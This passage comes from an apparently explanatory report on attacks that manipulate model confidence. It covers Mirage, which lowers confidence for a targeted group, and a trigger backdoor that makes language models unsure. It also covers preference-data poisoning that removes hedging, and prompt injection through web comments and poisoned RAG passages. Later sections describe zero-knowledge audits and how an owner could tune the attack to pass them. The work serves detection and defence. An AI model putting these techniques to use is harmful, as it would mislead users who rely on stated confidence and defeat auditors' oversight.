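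### How low the owner can go

A smaller e lowers confidence further and separates the group more clearly from everyone else. But it also reduces the true label's lead over the other labels, so small errors in training are more likely to change the predicted label. Rabanser and colleagues found that values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well.

The attack becomes much less useful at larger values of e. On UTKFace, the overlap between confidences inside and outside the region, where 0 means complete separation, was 0.11 at e = 0.15, 0.56 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.8. At 0.8, a confidence threshold that caught the targeted group would also catch many other people.

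At e = 0, the target no longer favours the true label, and accuracy in the region collapsed almost to guessing:

| Dataset | Region accuracy before | Region accuracy at e = 0 | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy at e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 100.0 | 33.79 | 97.62 | 94.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.98 | 6.11 | 83.98 | 82.43 |
| UTKFace | 61.68 | 9.14 | 56.91 | 42.28 |
| Credit | 93.61 | 51.34 | 91.71 | 90.96 |
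| Adult | 76.32 | 50.84 | 85.02 | 78.13 |

Rabanser and colleagues say that an accuracy audit would easily detect this version. That seems right for UTKFace, but overall accuracy on Credit fell by less than a percentage point. An auditor who had never seen the original model would probably need to measure accuracy within the group. On Adult, new errors in the group account for only about 2 of the 7 percentage points lost overall, so training towards a uniform target also made the model less accurate outside the group.

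*Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition* (Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to protect people from a model's confident predictions about them. In its example, an upload error distorts a photo of a harmless birthmark on a public forum. An insurer then runs the photo through a freely available skin-disease model, which confidently labels it melanoma. Ashiq and colleagues fine-tune the model to give every label equal probability on protected images while keeping its accuracy on the rest, so the insurer can only guess at the diagnosis.

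They report that uncertainty on the protected images was at least three times higher than in the original model, while accuracy dropped slightly. This is separate evidence that fine-tuning can lower confidence on chosen inputs, but it doesn't support Mirage's other claim, that the answers on those inputs can stay correct.

### Doing the same with labels

In Mirage, the owner changes the loss, so it is not data poisoning in the narrow sense. Rabanser and colleagues didn't test label flipping or noise in the input features, but they suggest that either might have similar effects, though it would be harder to tune and might reduce accuracy.

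In theory, a data-only attacker could produce the same target against a flexible model by randomly changing labels in the region until a fraction e + (1 − e)/C of the examples kept their true label. For the willows, this means changing about 81% of the labels, or 404 of the 500 training images, which is 0.8% of the CIFAR-100 training set. For the Adult region, it means changing 45% of the labels, or 3.8% of the full training set.

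These rates aren't impossibly high, but random labels make the attack less reliable. Suppose 100 similar people have the same true label, and each keeps it with probability 0.55. There is about a 13% chance that fewer than 50 keep it, and then most of their training labels are wrong. Mirage avoids this because it gives every example the exact target probabilities.

An attacker who knows the abstention threshold could aim for a much smaller drop in confidence. If the true probability is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.90, flipping 11% of the group's labels in a two-class task lowers the learned probability to 0.85. For a group as small as the Credit region, that is 0.24% of the training labels. The correct label would still have a large majority, so the risk to accuracy would also be much smaller. Zhao and colleagues found that networks became underconfident on classes with noisier labels, which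 suggests that this could work for whole classes. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests it on a group like the one in the loan example.

### Raising confidence for a group

An owner might also want to make a model overconfident about a group, so that its mistakes pass without review. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the work on Mirage, mentions hiding errors as well as denying service. But its experiments with Mirage, like those in the Mirage paper, only lower confidence.

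Overconfidence can again be at most 1 minus accuracy, or about 38 percentage points for the UTKFace region and 8 for the willows. The lemma also applies to overconfidence, because the owner can add a constant to one class's logit. This raises confidence on inputs the model already assigns to that class, but may also change other predictions in the box to that class.

Mirage's own loss may offer a better method. Consider a two-class task in which class 1 has true probability h, and a flexible model that doesn't memorise individual labels. Minimising the divergence inside the region gives class 1 the odds

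$$\frac{f}{1-f}=\left(\frac{1+e}{1-e}\right)^{2h-1}$$

The model gives the same answer for any e above zero, but its confidence can be too low or too high. For h = 0.80, confidence is 0.53 at e = 0.10 and 0.79 at e = 0.80, the highest e in the experiments apart from the limiting case. It would be 0.96 at e = 0.99, so a large enough e should make the model overconfident on uncertain cases.

This result depends on the order in which the code puts the two distributions in the divergence. The formula holds if the model's distribution comes first, as in the paper. If the target comes first, as in cross-entropy, the learned probability is (1 − e)/2 + eh, which never exceeds h when class 1 is more likely.

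To avoid this complication, the owner could relabel the region's training examples with the original model's answers, much as a data-only attacker might replace minority labels, and then continue training with ordinary cross-entropy. Neither method appears to have been tested in published work.

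## Evidence from language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option letters can serve as confidence, just like a classifier's output. The model can also express confidence in the text it generates, either by giving a figure such as 80% when asked or by hedging with words like "possibly". Confidence expressed this way need not match the token probabilities.

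The doubt a model expresses in words often doesn't match the probability it gives to its answer. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, compared the wording of nine models' reasoning with the probability each model then gave to its chosen option. All nine were overconfident, even though their reasoning included expressions of doubt. In one model, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence in the final answer, and "double check" with lower confidence.

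Ozaki and colleagues also told the models to avoid phrases linked to high confidence, and report that this improved calibration without hurting performance. But one model's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.1% as its ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079. Telling the models to use the phrases should have made calibration worse, yet it improved ECE in five of the nine models. So it is still unclear whether the wording affects the probabilities or is only correlated with them.

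Changes to token probabilities are easier to notice in open-ended text than in multiple-choice tests. A chatbot usually samples its words from these probabilities, so flattening or sharpening them changes what it writes, as in the garbled GPT-2 passage from the federated experiments. A system that picks the most likely option on a multiple-choice test gives the same answer unless a different option becomes the most likely.

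### A backdoor that makes a model unsure

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that makes a language model unsure when a trigger is present, without changing its answer. The attacker fine-tunes an existing model with a modified loss, so this is a training-procedure attack.

They first recorded the model's answers to 2,000 questions, 500 each from tests of general knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension (CosmosQA), commonsense inference (HellaSwag) and dialogue (HaluDial). Each question had six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above". Half of the fine-tuning examples carried the trigger. For these examples, a Kullback–Leibler divergence term pushed the option probabilities towards equality, while a cross-entropy term was meant to preserve the model's original answer.

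The paper doesn't say outright that the cross-entropy term covers the triggered questions. If it does, and the divergence has weight λ, the loss on a triggered question with C options is lowest when the original answer has probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{C}$$

and the other options share the rest equally. This is the target used in Mirage, with e = 1/(1 + λ). With six options and λ = 9, the original answer gets 0.25 and each of the others 0.15.

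Zeng and colleagues used a short string placed before the final "Answer:" as one trigger, and for another they changed "Answer:" to "The answer is". For a third, they had GPT-4 put the part of the prompt before the question into Shakespearean style. Their test questions came from a summarisation dataset not used in fine-tuning. They counted how often the trigger raised the entropy of the option probabilities and how often it enlarged the conformal prediction set, and reported the lower of the two rates.

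With the short string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Mistral's rate fell to 76.8% and the others were at 100%. On medical exam questions with four options, Mistral's rate was 57.2%, while the other models' rates stayed high. These rates measure how often uncertainty rose but not by how much, since even one extra option in the prediction set counts as a success. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions left Mistral's rate at 100%, presumably because none of those questions contained the trigger.

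Zeng and colleagues showed that an attacker can use a trigger to change a language model's uncertainty without changing its answers. Their experiment doesn't show that clean inputs are affected, because they deliberately preserved the model's behaviour on questions without the trigger.

(Clean inputs may have been affected by accident, though. On clean questions the fine-tuning treated the model's own answers as correct, which removes all disagreement from the labels and should push confidence up. The paper's check on clean questions is their accuracy, which would not reveal this.)

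An owner could presumably lower confidence on clean inputs too by applying the same loss to every question, without a trigger. Someone who can supply only data might imitate the divergence loss by labeling triggered questions with random option letters, much as Lorenz and colleagues did with images.

Later work has also attacked stated confidence, but by altering prompts. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, use typos, synonyms and added strings of words to reduce average stated confidence by up to 30%. These attacks also changed many answers. They list the backdoor among earlier attacks on output probabilities, and note that adding one such string to an operator's system prompt would also distort confidence on users' ordinary questions. The model is unchanged, so removing the string would undo the attack.

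### Fine-tuning that changes the hedging

Developers also change how sure a model sounds for benign reasons, and their experiments give some idea of what an attacker could do with the same kind of data. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) presents Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method meant to make models hedge when their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

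They took 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult set of factual questions, and sampled ten answers to each. For each answer, they measured how many of the other nine did not contradict it, then inserted a phrase expressing the matching level of confidence. The phrases ranged from "impossible", for at most 10% agreement, through "possible" and "likely" to "certain", for more than 90%. Fine-tuning a model on these roughly 56,500 answers took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

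Their main score is 1 when the wording matches the model's consistency perfectly and about 0.5 when the two are unrelated. The table gives the results for OLMo2 13B, a language model whose training data are public.

| Test questions | Score before | Score after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.52 | 0.78 | 23.6% | 21.9% |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.76 | 44.7% | 41.4% |
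| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.77 | 66.1% | 65.7% |

The model learned to hedge from PopQA alone, but it also hedged on the other two datasets. Asking the original model to express uncertainty raised its score to 0.60 at most. When Eikema and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question, the mix of answers was close to what it had been before fine-tuning, which had changed the wording much more than the content.

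This score compares the model's wording with its consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. But the published counts of each phrase allow a rough estimate of calibration. If each phrase is assigned the middle of its range, the fine-tuned model expressed an average confidence of about 29% on PopQA and was correct 22% of the time. The original model tended to answer without hedging. If readers take a plain answer as at least 95% certain, fine-tuning lowered expressed confidence on clean inputs by more than 60 percentage points and accuracy by less than 2.

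Here the change improved calibration, but the same technique could worsen it. In another run, Eikema and colleagues replaced the nine phrases with a different set, from "highly improbable" to "definite", and the score was 0.80. The fine-tuning data therefore determine which phrase the model attaches to which level of consistency. An attacker could move every phrase up the scale without changing the answers, so that an answer with about 50% consistency comes with "very likely". This would add no factual errors for someone checking the data to find.

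The experiment differs from a realistic attack mainly in the amount of poisoned data. All 56,500 examples contained a chosen phrase, equivalent to a poisoning rate of 100%, so the results don't show what effect a rate of 1% would have.

### Preferences for answers that sound sure

After this kind of fine-tuning, developers often train a model on preferences. Annotators compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher, while limiting how much the language model changes.

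Training on human feedback will discourage hedging if annotators like confident answers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, cite this as one proposed explanation for the overconfident wording of English-language models. Ozaki and colleagues likewise cite earlier studies that attribute overconfidence to instruction tuning and training on human feedback. These explanations concern ordinary training and are not tests of what an attacker could add.

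The standard theory of preference training does suggest that an attacker might need to change very little. Suppose annotators see plain and hedged versions of the same answer and prefer the plain one with probability p. The usual reward model then gives the plain version a reward that is higher by log(p/(1−p)). If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, the fully trained model π satisfies

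$$\frac{\pi(\text{plain})}{\pi(\text{hedged})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{plain})}{\pi_0(\text{hedged})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, a common setting, the exponent is 10. If annotators are evenly split, nothing changes. If 55% prefer the plain version, its odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that used to hedge half the time would hedge about 12% of the time. At 60%, the factor is 58. Preference training thus magnifies the label frequencies that ordinary training would only reproduce, and it does so by raising the odds to a power, as the federated attack did.

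If a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 of which compare a plain answer with a hedged one, and annotators are evenly split on those 1,000, then changing 50 of their choices produces the 55% case. That is a poisoning rate of 0.05%. The attacker could just as easily make the model hedge more. In either direction, the attacker need not change any choice between a right answer and a wrong one.

Real training will probably fall short of this because developers stop before the model reaches the theoretical optimum, and a reward model that has learned from all 100,000 comparisons will not score hedging separately from length, tone and correctness. An experiment would have to alter only such pairs, train with the usual code, and measure both accuracy and how often wrong answers are hedged.

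### Tracing a stated confidence to its training data

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked which training texts lead a model to state a particular confidence. They used models with public training data, mainly the OLMo family. Each model answered a question, then gave the probability that its answer was right.

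For each case, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence figure and the model's reply. They estimated each text's influence by comparing its gradient with the gradient from the model's whole exchange. The closer the two gradients are in direction, the more a training step on the text should make that exchange more likely.

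Texts about the subject matter had more influence than generic texts about confidence in about 59% of comparisons in OLMo2-7B (a ratio of 1.42 to 1), but in only about 44% in OLMo2-13B (0.78 to 1). Xia and colleagues suggest that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

That would help an attacker, who could add general-purpose text with confident figures in it without needing to know what users will ask. But the evidence for it is indirect, because nobody retrained a model with the texts added or removed, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates sometimes predict the effects of retraining poorly.

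They also repeated the calculation without the stated confidence, and the ratio for OLMo2-13B fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. They interpret this as evidence that the method is robust. It could equally mean that the method mostly detects similarity to the question, answer and prompt, and reveals little about why the model said 90% rather than 60%.

### When confidence statements are rare in the training data

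A data-only attacker can change the confidence a model states in its text more directly than its token probabilities. To make a classifier overconfident, the attacker has to remove or outweigh labels that disagree with the majority. To raise a stated figure, they can write "95%" into the training text, which is no harder than writing "30%", and the answers beside the figures can all be correct.

The earlier limit on flexible models also offers less protection here because it assumes that test inputs resemble the clean training data as a whole. Requests for a confidence figure could be rare in training but make up all the traffic in a system that asks for one after every answer.

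For example, suppose a fine-tuning set has 100,000 examples, of which 1,000 state a confidence, averaging 70%. The attacker adds 1,000 examples on similar questions that all state 95%. The poisoning rate is about 1%, but half of the examples that state a confidence are now poisoned. A flexible model that samples its replies would state 82.5% on average. A model that always writes its most likely reply might say 95% nearly every time, because the poisoned examples all give the same figure while the clean ones vary.

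This effect also made 1% of poison enough for the image trigger of Lorenz and colleagues. In their attack, someone still had to add the trigger at test time, whereas here the system's own request for a confidence figure acts as the trigger on every clean input. The weak point in the argument is that a language model also learns about confidence from its much larger pre-training data, which the attacker's 1,000 examples would have to override. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning shows that 56,500 examples are enough to override what the model learned in pre-training about hedging.

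Khan and Misri's run with 10% of labels flipped is still the closest thing to a data-only test for token probabilities. It did not involve confidence stated as numbers or hedges.

### How people respond to confident wording

An attack that changes how confident a model sounds would matter only if people acted on the model's wording. Rathi and colleagues tested this in two stages. They asked GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024, to answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and to include an expression of certainty or doubt. Crowdworkers rated the strength of GPT-4o's expressions, and a classifier trained on those ratings rated the Llama models' expressions.

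They then recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
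|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who relied on strong wording | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o: strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o: all answers that were wrong | 19.0 | 23.7 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: strongly worded answers that were wrong | 38.0 | 62.7 | 76.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: all answers that were wrong | 40.6 | 62.8 | 77.0 | 68.7 |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong less often than its answers overall, so strong wording was some indication that an answer was correct. It was almost no indication for the small Llama model, which in German got 76.8% of its strongly worded answers wrong, compared with 77.0% of all its answers.

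Multiplying the first two rows gives the chance that a strongly worded GPT-4o answer is wrong and a person relies on it, which is about 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but people also discounted the hedges more, so the extra hedging gave little protection. The calculation assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That may be fair for questions nobody can answer unaided, but it is doubtful when the reader knows something about the subject.

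Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on replies with no marker of confidence or doubt, such as "The answer is...", even more than on replies that express strong certainty. This is the result most useful to an attacker. To make people trust a model too much, it would be enough to remove the model's hedges, without adding expressions of certainty, and the remaining text would look normal.

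People were making choices about trivia, with nothing at stake and without seeing full answers on screen. Still, they relied less on hedged replies, so an attack that changed the hedging would probably change what people do.

### Poisoned material that the model reads

Some of the largest calibration failures measured in language models come from attacks that poison the material a model reads while in use, without tampering with its training or changing its weights.

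In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four models built to make quick decisions for software that controls a web browser. One of the developers uses a training method designed to make the probabilities match outcomes. The 1,440 tasks were simple calculations from records on a web page, and the attacker controlled only a comment on the same page. Some comments gave a false result, and others gave a false meaning for the records, such as A standing for −2 when the page gave it as 2.

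On clean pages, the models averaged 91.0% accuracy and 2.6% ECE. Mean ECE rose to 36.7% with the false results and 36.1% with the false meanings. At least one of the two comments led the model to the attacker's chosen action in 81.2% of tasks. In six of the eight combinations of model and comment type, most of the decisions that changed from right to wrong had confidence of at least 0.8, so a confidence threshold at that level would have accepted most of these errors.

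Instructions to weigh outside claims cautiously made false results less effective, but they made false meanings more effective in three of the four models. Reasoning briefly before answering worked better. On 48 matched tasks with poisoned pages, one of the decision models was right 38.5% of the time. A version of the same base model that reasoned first was right 95.8% of the time, but took nearly seven times as long.

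A poisoned document collection can have a similar effect. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up relevant passages and gives them to the language model along with the question. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested one such system on UK building regulations. The attacker added five false passages for each of 75 questions, half of the 150 in the test.

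The model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, which He converted to probabilities. ECE rose from 0.104 with the clean collection to 0.309 with the poisoned one, an increase of 0.205 (95% interval 0.129 to 0.284). With the clean collection, 91.4% of answers rated 5 were correct, compared with 61.6% after poisoning. The ratings no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones any better than chance.

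In a separate run, he also measured how strongly the answers were worded. Poisoning reduced accuracy among answered questions by 21.6 points, but it reduced the share of strongly asserted answers by only 4.3 points. The result covers two of the signals, neither of which gave users much warning, but it comes from one system and one language model.

In both studies, ECE rose largely because accuracy fell while confidence stayed high. The kind of poisoning this report covers would change the model's confidence but not its accuracy. The inputs were not clean either. The questions in He's study were ordinary, but the model read the false passages along with them, and deleting those passages would restore its calibration.

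## Tests of detection and repair

The most direct way to check a suspect model is to measure its calibration on a reference set, which consists of labelled examples that the auditor trusts. With more examples, the auditor can detect smaller gaps between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 3 points with 100 examples and 1.3 points with 500. A 5-point gap between accuracy and confidence is 1.7 standard errors with 100 examples, which could easily be chance, and 3.7 with 500. An auditor needs about 280 examples to detect such a gap 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

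Larger gaps between confidence and accuracy can be detected with far fewer test examples. In the Mirage attack, a model's owner lowers its confidence for a chosen group, and the target for pictures of willows was 0.19. If the model's accuracy on willows were also 0.19, it would get five in a row right about once in 4,000 tries.

Finding a poisoned group is harder than testing a known one. If a group makes up 1% of the population, an auditor who samples at random needs about 10,000 examples to get 100 from the group. An auditor who suspects a particular group can sample it directly, but the owner may have chosen any of many groups, and testing them all produces false alarms. With 100 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, an unpoisoned model would fail about five tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%, the auditor would have to ignore gaps between confidence and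 accuracy smaller than about 3.5 standard errors, or about 10 percentage points with 100 examples per group.

### Why one measure is not enough

The signed gap shows the direction of the error, but overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out, as in the earlier example with 1,000 predictions. ECE prevents errors in different bins from cancelling, but sampling noise inflates it because the absolute value turns every chance deviation into a positive error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 500 predictions, and an auditor sorts them into ten equal bins with accuracy near 90% in each. The measured ECE will average about 0.034, so a value of 0.03 from a sample of that size is not evidence of a fault.

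Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose 2% of a lender's applicants belong to a group for which the model is right 95% of the time, and the owner lowers their confidence to 0.65. Another 8% are hard cases that the model gets right 57.5% of the time, and the owner raises their confidence to 0.65 as well. Accuracy across the bin is

$$\frac{2\times0.95+8\times0.575}{10}=0.65$$

The error in this bin is zero. If the model is calibrated for everyone else, the signed gap and ECE are also zero, even though the group is underconfident by 30 points. Only measuring the group separately would reveal its underconfidence. The documentation of calzone, a software package for measuring calibration, similarly warns that results can mislead if the data do not cover the relevant clinical or demographic groups.

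### An audit that keeps the model secret

An auditor needs the confidence values a model actually produces, but a company may not want to hand over its model. *Confidential Guardian*, the paper that introduced Mirage, proposes an audit based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a common illustration, a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that the colours differ. The holder hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who sees no difference can only guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million tries. After 20 right answers, the holder can be confident that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

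In the audit, Rabanser and colleagues protect each secret value x with a tag:

$$M=K+\Delta x$$

The owner holds x and M, and the auditor holds the random keys K and Δ. To claim a different x later, the owner would have to guess Δ to make a matching tag. Adding the tags of two values gives a valid tag for their sum, so proving totals takes little work. This is one reason to audit calibration, which depends mostly on totals.

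The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor and owner agree on a reference set, a number of confidence bins and a tolerance α.
2. The owner commits to the model. This works like handing over a sealed envelope, because the auditor can't read the weights and the owner can't change them.
3. For each reference example, the owner proves that the committed model really produces the probabilities used in the audit.
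4. The owner proves which bin each prediction belongs in, and keeps hidden totals for each bin of the predictions, the correct answers and the confidences.
5. The owner proves that every bin satisfies the condition below, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

$$\bigl|\text{correct answers}-\text{sum of confidences}\bigr|\;\le\;\alpha\times\text{number of predictions}$$

Since ECE is a weighted average of the bin errors, a model that passes also has an ECE of at most α. The audit measures only the error of each bin as a whole, so the lender in the example above would pass. The auditor could address this by repeating the audit with a reference set drawn only from the group.

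The auditor should also make the owner commit to a model before the owner sees the examples. Otherwise the owner could train the model to behave well on those examples alone. The proofs cover only the committed model, so the owner would have to prove later decisions against the same commitment to show that customers get the model that passed.

### Results and costs

The table gives the results for Mirage. The bin error is for the bin that contains the target confidence, and the last column is the time per example multiplied by the size of the reference set.

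| Dataset | Group's share | ECE before | ECE after | Bin error after | Seconds per example | Time for the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 5.31% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 | 0.033 | 14 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 | under 333 | up to 39 days |
| UTKFace | 22.92% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 | 18 days |
| Credit | 2.16% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 | 1 hour |
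| Adult | 8.39% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 | 2 hours |

Rabanser and colleagues ran both sides of the proof on one laptop, and the times for the two image datasets are estimates. Images also require a lot of data traffic, about 1.27 gigabytes per example for UTKFace, or 6 terabytes for the full set. A faster computer would help, but an auditor would save more time by choosing examples well. At 333 seconds each, checking 100 examples from a suspected group takes about nine hours, while checking the 10,000 random examples needed to include 100 from that group takes more than five weeks.

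Choosing the tolerance is difficult. The paper suggests that an auditor might allow an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03. At 0.03, the honest models for the Gaussian mixture, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace would fail, and the attacked models for Credit and Adult would pass. Checking every bin would catch those two attacked models, but the three honest ones would still fail, because a model's worst bin error is never smaller than its ECE.

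Checking each bin separately can also fail a well-calibrated model by chance when a bin holds few predictions. Suppose a bin holds 20 predictions, all with a confidence of 0.55, and the model is perfectly calibrated. With a tolerance of 0.03, the bin passes only if exactly 11 predictions are right, which happens about 18% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues advise auditors to account for sampling error when they set the tolerance, but the condition they prove uses the same tolerance for every bin, whatever its size.

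An owner can also make the attack milder by raising e, the lead that Mirage leaves the true label over the others. At e = 0.8, ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.068, almost the same as the honest model's 0.066. The bin error was still 0.122, though the attack is also less useful at that setting.

Removing the true label's lead altogether (e = 0) lowers accuracy in the group to match the low confidence, so the model looks calibrated. On Credit, ECE was 0.014, the error in the targeted bin was 0.025 and overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. These figures would pass a tolerance of 0.03 and a casual accuracy check, even though accuracy for the targeted borrowers dropped from 94% to 51%. The auditor therefore needs to measure accuracy by group as well as calibration.

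The audit also fails if the reference set leaves out the affected group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the group's examples from the reference sets for Credit, Adult and the two image datasets, detection became less reliable on all four. They also describe a variant in which the owner supplies the reference set. This costs less, but a dishonest owner could remove the evidence from the set.

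### An ECE figure that does not add up

The rise in ECE on CIFAR-100, from 0.0662 to 0.1821, is too large for an attack on only the willow images, which make up 1% of the total. Each image has a weight of 1/10,000 in ECE, and the gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the willow images can add at most 0.01 in their new bins. Moving them out of their old bins can add at most another 0.01, if they had been offsetting other errors there. The other 99% of images would have to account for at least about 0.096 of the rise.

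A rough estimate for all five datasets multiplies the group's share by the difference between its accuracy and its target confidence.

| Dataset | Rise in ECE expected from the group | Rise reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 0.116 |
| UTKFace | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Credit | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Adult | 0.018 | 0.013 |

The estimate assumes that the group was calibrated before the attack and doesn't share bins with other inputs afterwards. Side effects on other inputs could account for most of the differences, but the estimate for CIFAR-100 is off by a factor of 16.

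Neither the paper nor its appendix explains the figure. Fine-tuning may have worsened the model's calibration on other images, but then the damage must have depended on e, because ECE was only 0.128 at e = 0.5 and 0.068 at e = 0.8. The calculation may instead have given every bin equal weight, contrary to the paper's formula. With ten equally weighted bins, an error of 0.58 in one nearly empty bin would add about 0.06 to the ECE, and the paper reports that neighbouring bins can also be miscalibrated. Rabanser and colleagues published the code for the calibration metrics, so rerunning it could settle the question.

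Until then, an attack on 1% of inputs is unlikely to show up clearly in ECE, because a rise of 0.007 is well within the sampling noise of most reference sets. The large error in the targeted bin is more believable, since willows probably make up most of that bin.

### Whether anyone tampered with the model

A failed audit shows that a model is miscalibrated, but not why. Networks are often overconfident without any tampering, and label smoothing or an unusual training temperature can also distort confidence. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failed audit does not by itself prove tampering and should lead to further investigation. They also suggest that auditors may need a looser tolerance where some classes are rare. That is fair to honest developers, but it also lets an owner who targets a small group distort confidence more without failing the audit.

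An investigator with access to the training data and code could retrain the model in two ways and compare the results with the suspect model. Training on trusted data with the owner's code tests the data, while training on the suspect data with standard code tests the training procedure. If the signed gap between confidence and accuracy disappears in only one of these experiments, the problem came from the part that experiment replaced. Each experiment should be repeated with several random seeds. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, five runs of each kind give the difference between their means a standard error of about 0.6 points.

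The trusted dataset has to be about as large as the suspect one, or the investigator should cut both to the same size. Zhao and colleagues found that a network trained on a tenth of the data was more overconfident, so a small trusted dataset could make an underconfidence attack look larger than it is, or hide an overconfidence attack.

An auditor can do much of the work of comparing models without labels. If two models give the same answers on a set of ordinary inputs but one is 10 points more confident, the auditor needs labels only to find out which is better calibrated. This makes it easier to search for an affected group, because unlabelled examples are usually easy to collect.

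In theory, an owner could prove in zero knowledge that they followed an agreed training procedure. Rabanser and colleagues consider this currently infeasible for all but simple models. Such a proof also would not protect against poisoned data, because a model trained by the agreed procedure still learns from whatever data it is given.

Even a clear difference in confidence between groups does not establish intent. The model may be less confident on one group because annotators found its cases hard and labelled them inconsistently. Deliberate label flips would produce the same pattern, so to tell them apart the investigator would have to relabel a sample of the group's training examples or find out where the labels came from.

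### Cleaning the training data

A developer who suspects the data can try to remove the poison before training. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a method that needs only a small set of examples that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. They first train a network on a separate dataset to place similar images close together. For each training image x, the method then takes a weighted average of the experts' verdicts:

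$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(x,x_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(x,x_j)}}$$

Here g is 1 for a verified poisoned example and 0 for a verified clean one, sim is the similarity between two images, and τ controls how much more weight the most similar examples get. With τ = 10, one poisoned example at similarity 0.9 and one clean example at 0.5 would give a score of 0.98.

The method is meant to detect poison that people struggle to see. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with small pixel changes and correct labels. In tests on CIFAR-10 against attacks that need no trigger, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

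Their stated goals, which do not include calibration, are to make the attack fail, preserve accuracy and discard few examples. The method might still help against the poison that Li and colleagues used to shrink prediction sets, since that attack also alters pixels slightly. It would probably miss randomly flipped labels, because the score depends only on the image and a mislabelled image has normal pixels.

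Filters that use labels can find random flips, but they can also make a model overconfident. One filter that Han and colleagues describe removes an example if its label disagrees with the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Suppose 80 of every 100 labels at similar inputs are class 1. The filter would remove the other 20, and a flexible model would then learn a probability of 1 instead of 0.80. An attacker could cause the same overconfidence by changing the minority labels. A developer who measured only accuracy afterwards might think the cleaning had worked. If the filter discards no more than 2% of the data, a flexible model's predicted probabilities shift by at most about 2 percentage points on average, but the shift could be much larger for ambiguous inputs.

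### Worst-case guarantees

A certification method calculates the most harm that any allowed poison could do, rather than looking for poison. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. On/off variables record which training examples the attacker changes, up to a limit of n. Solving the problem exactly gives the strongest possible attack and a guarantee that no other attack within the limit can do more harm.

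This guarantee covers an attacker who supplies only data, including one who flips labels or replaces examples. But it holds only for one random seed and one order of the training data, and the demonstrations use small linear models.

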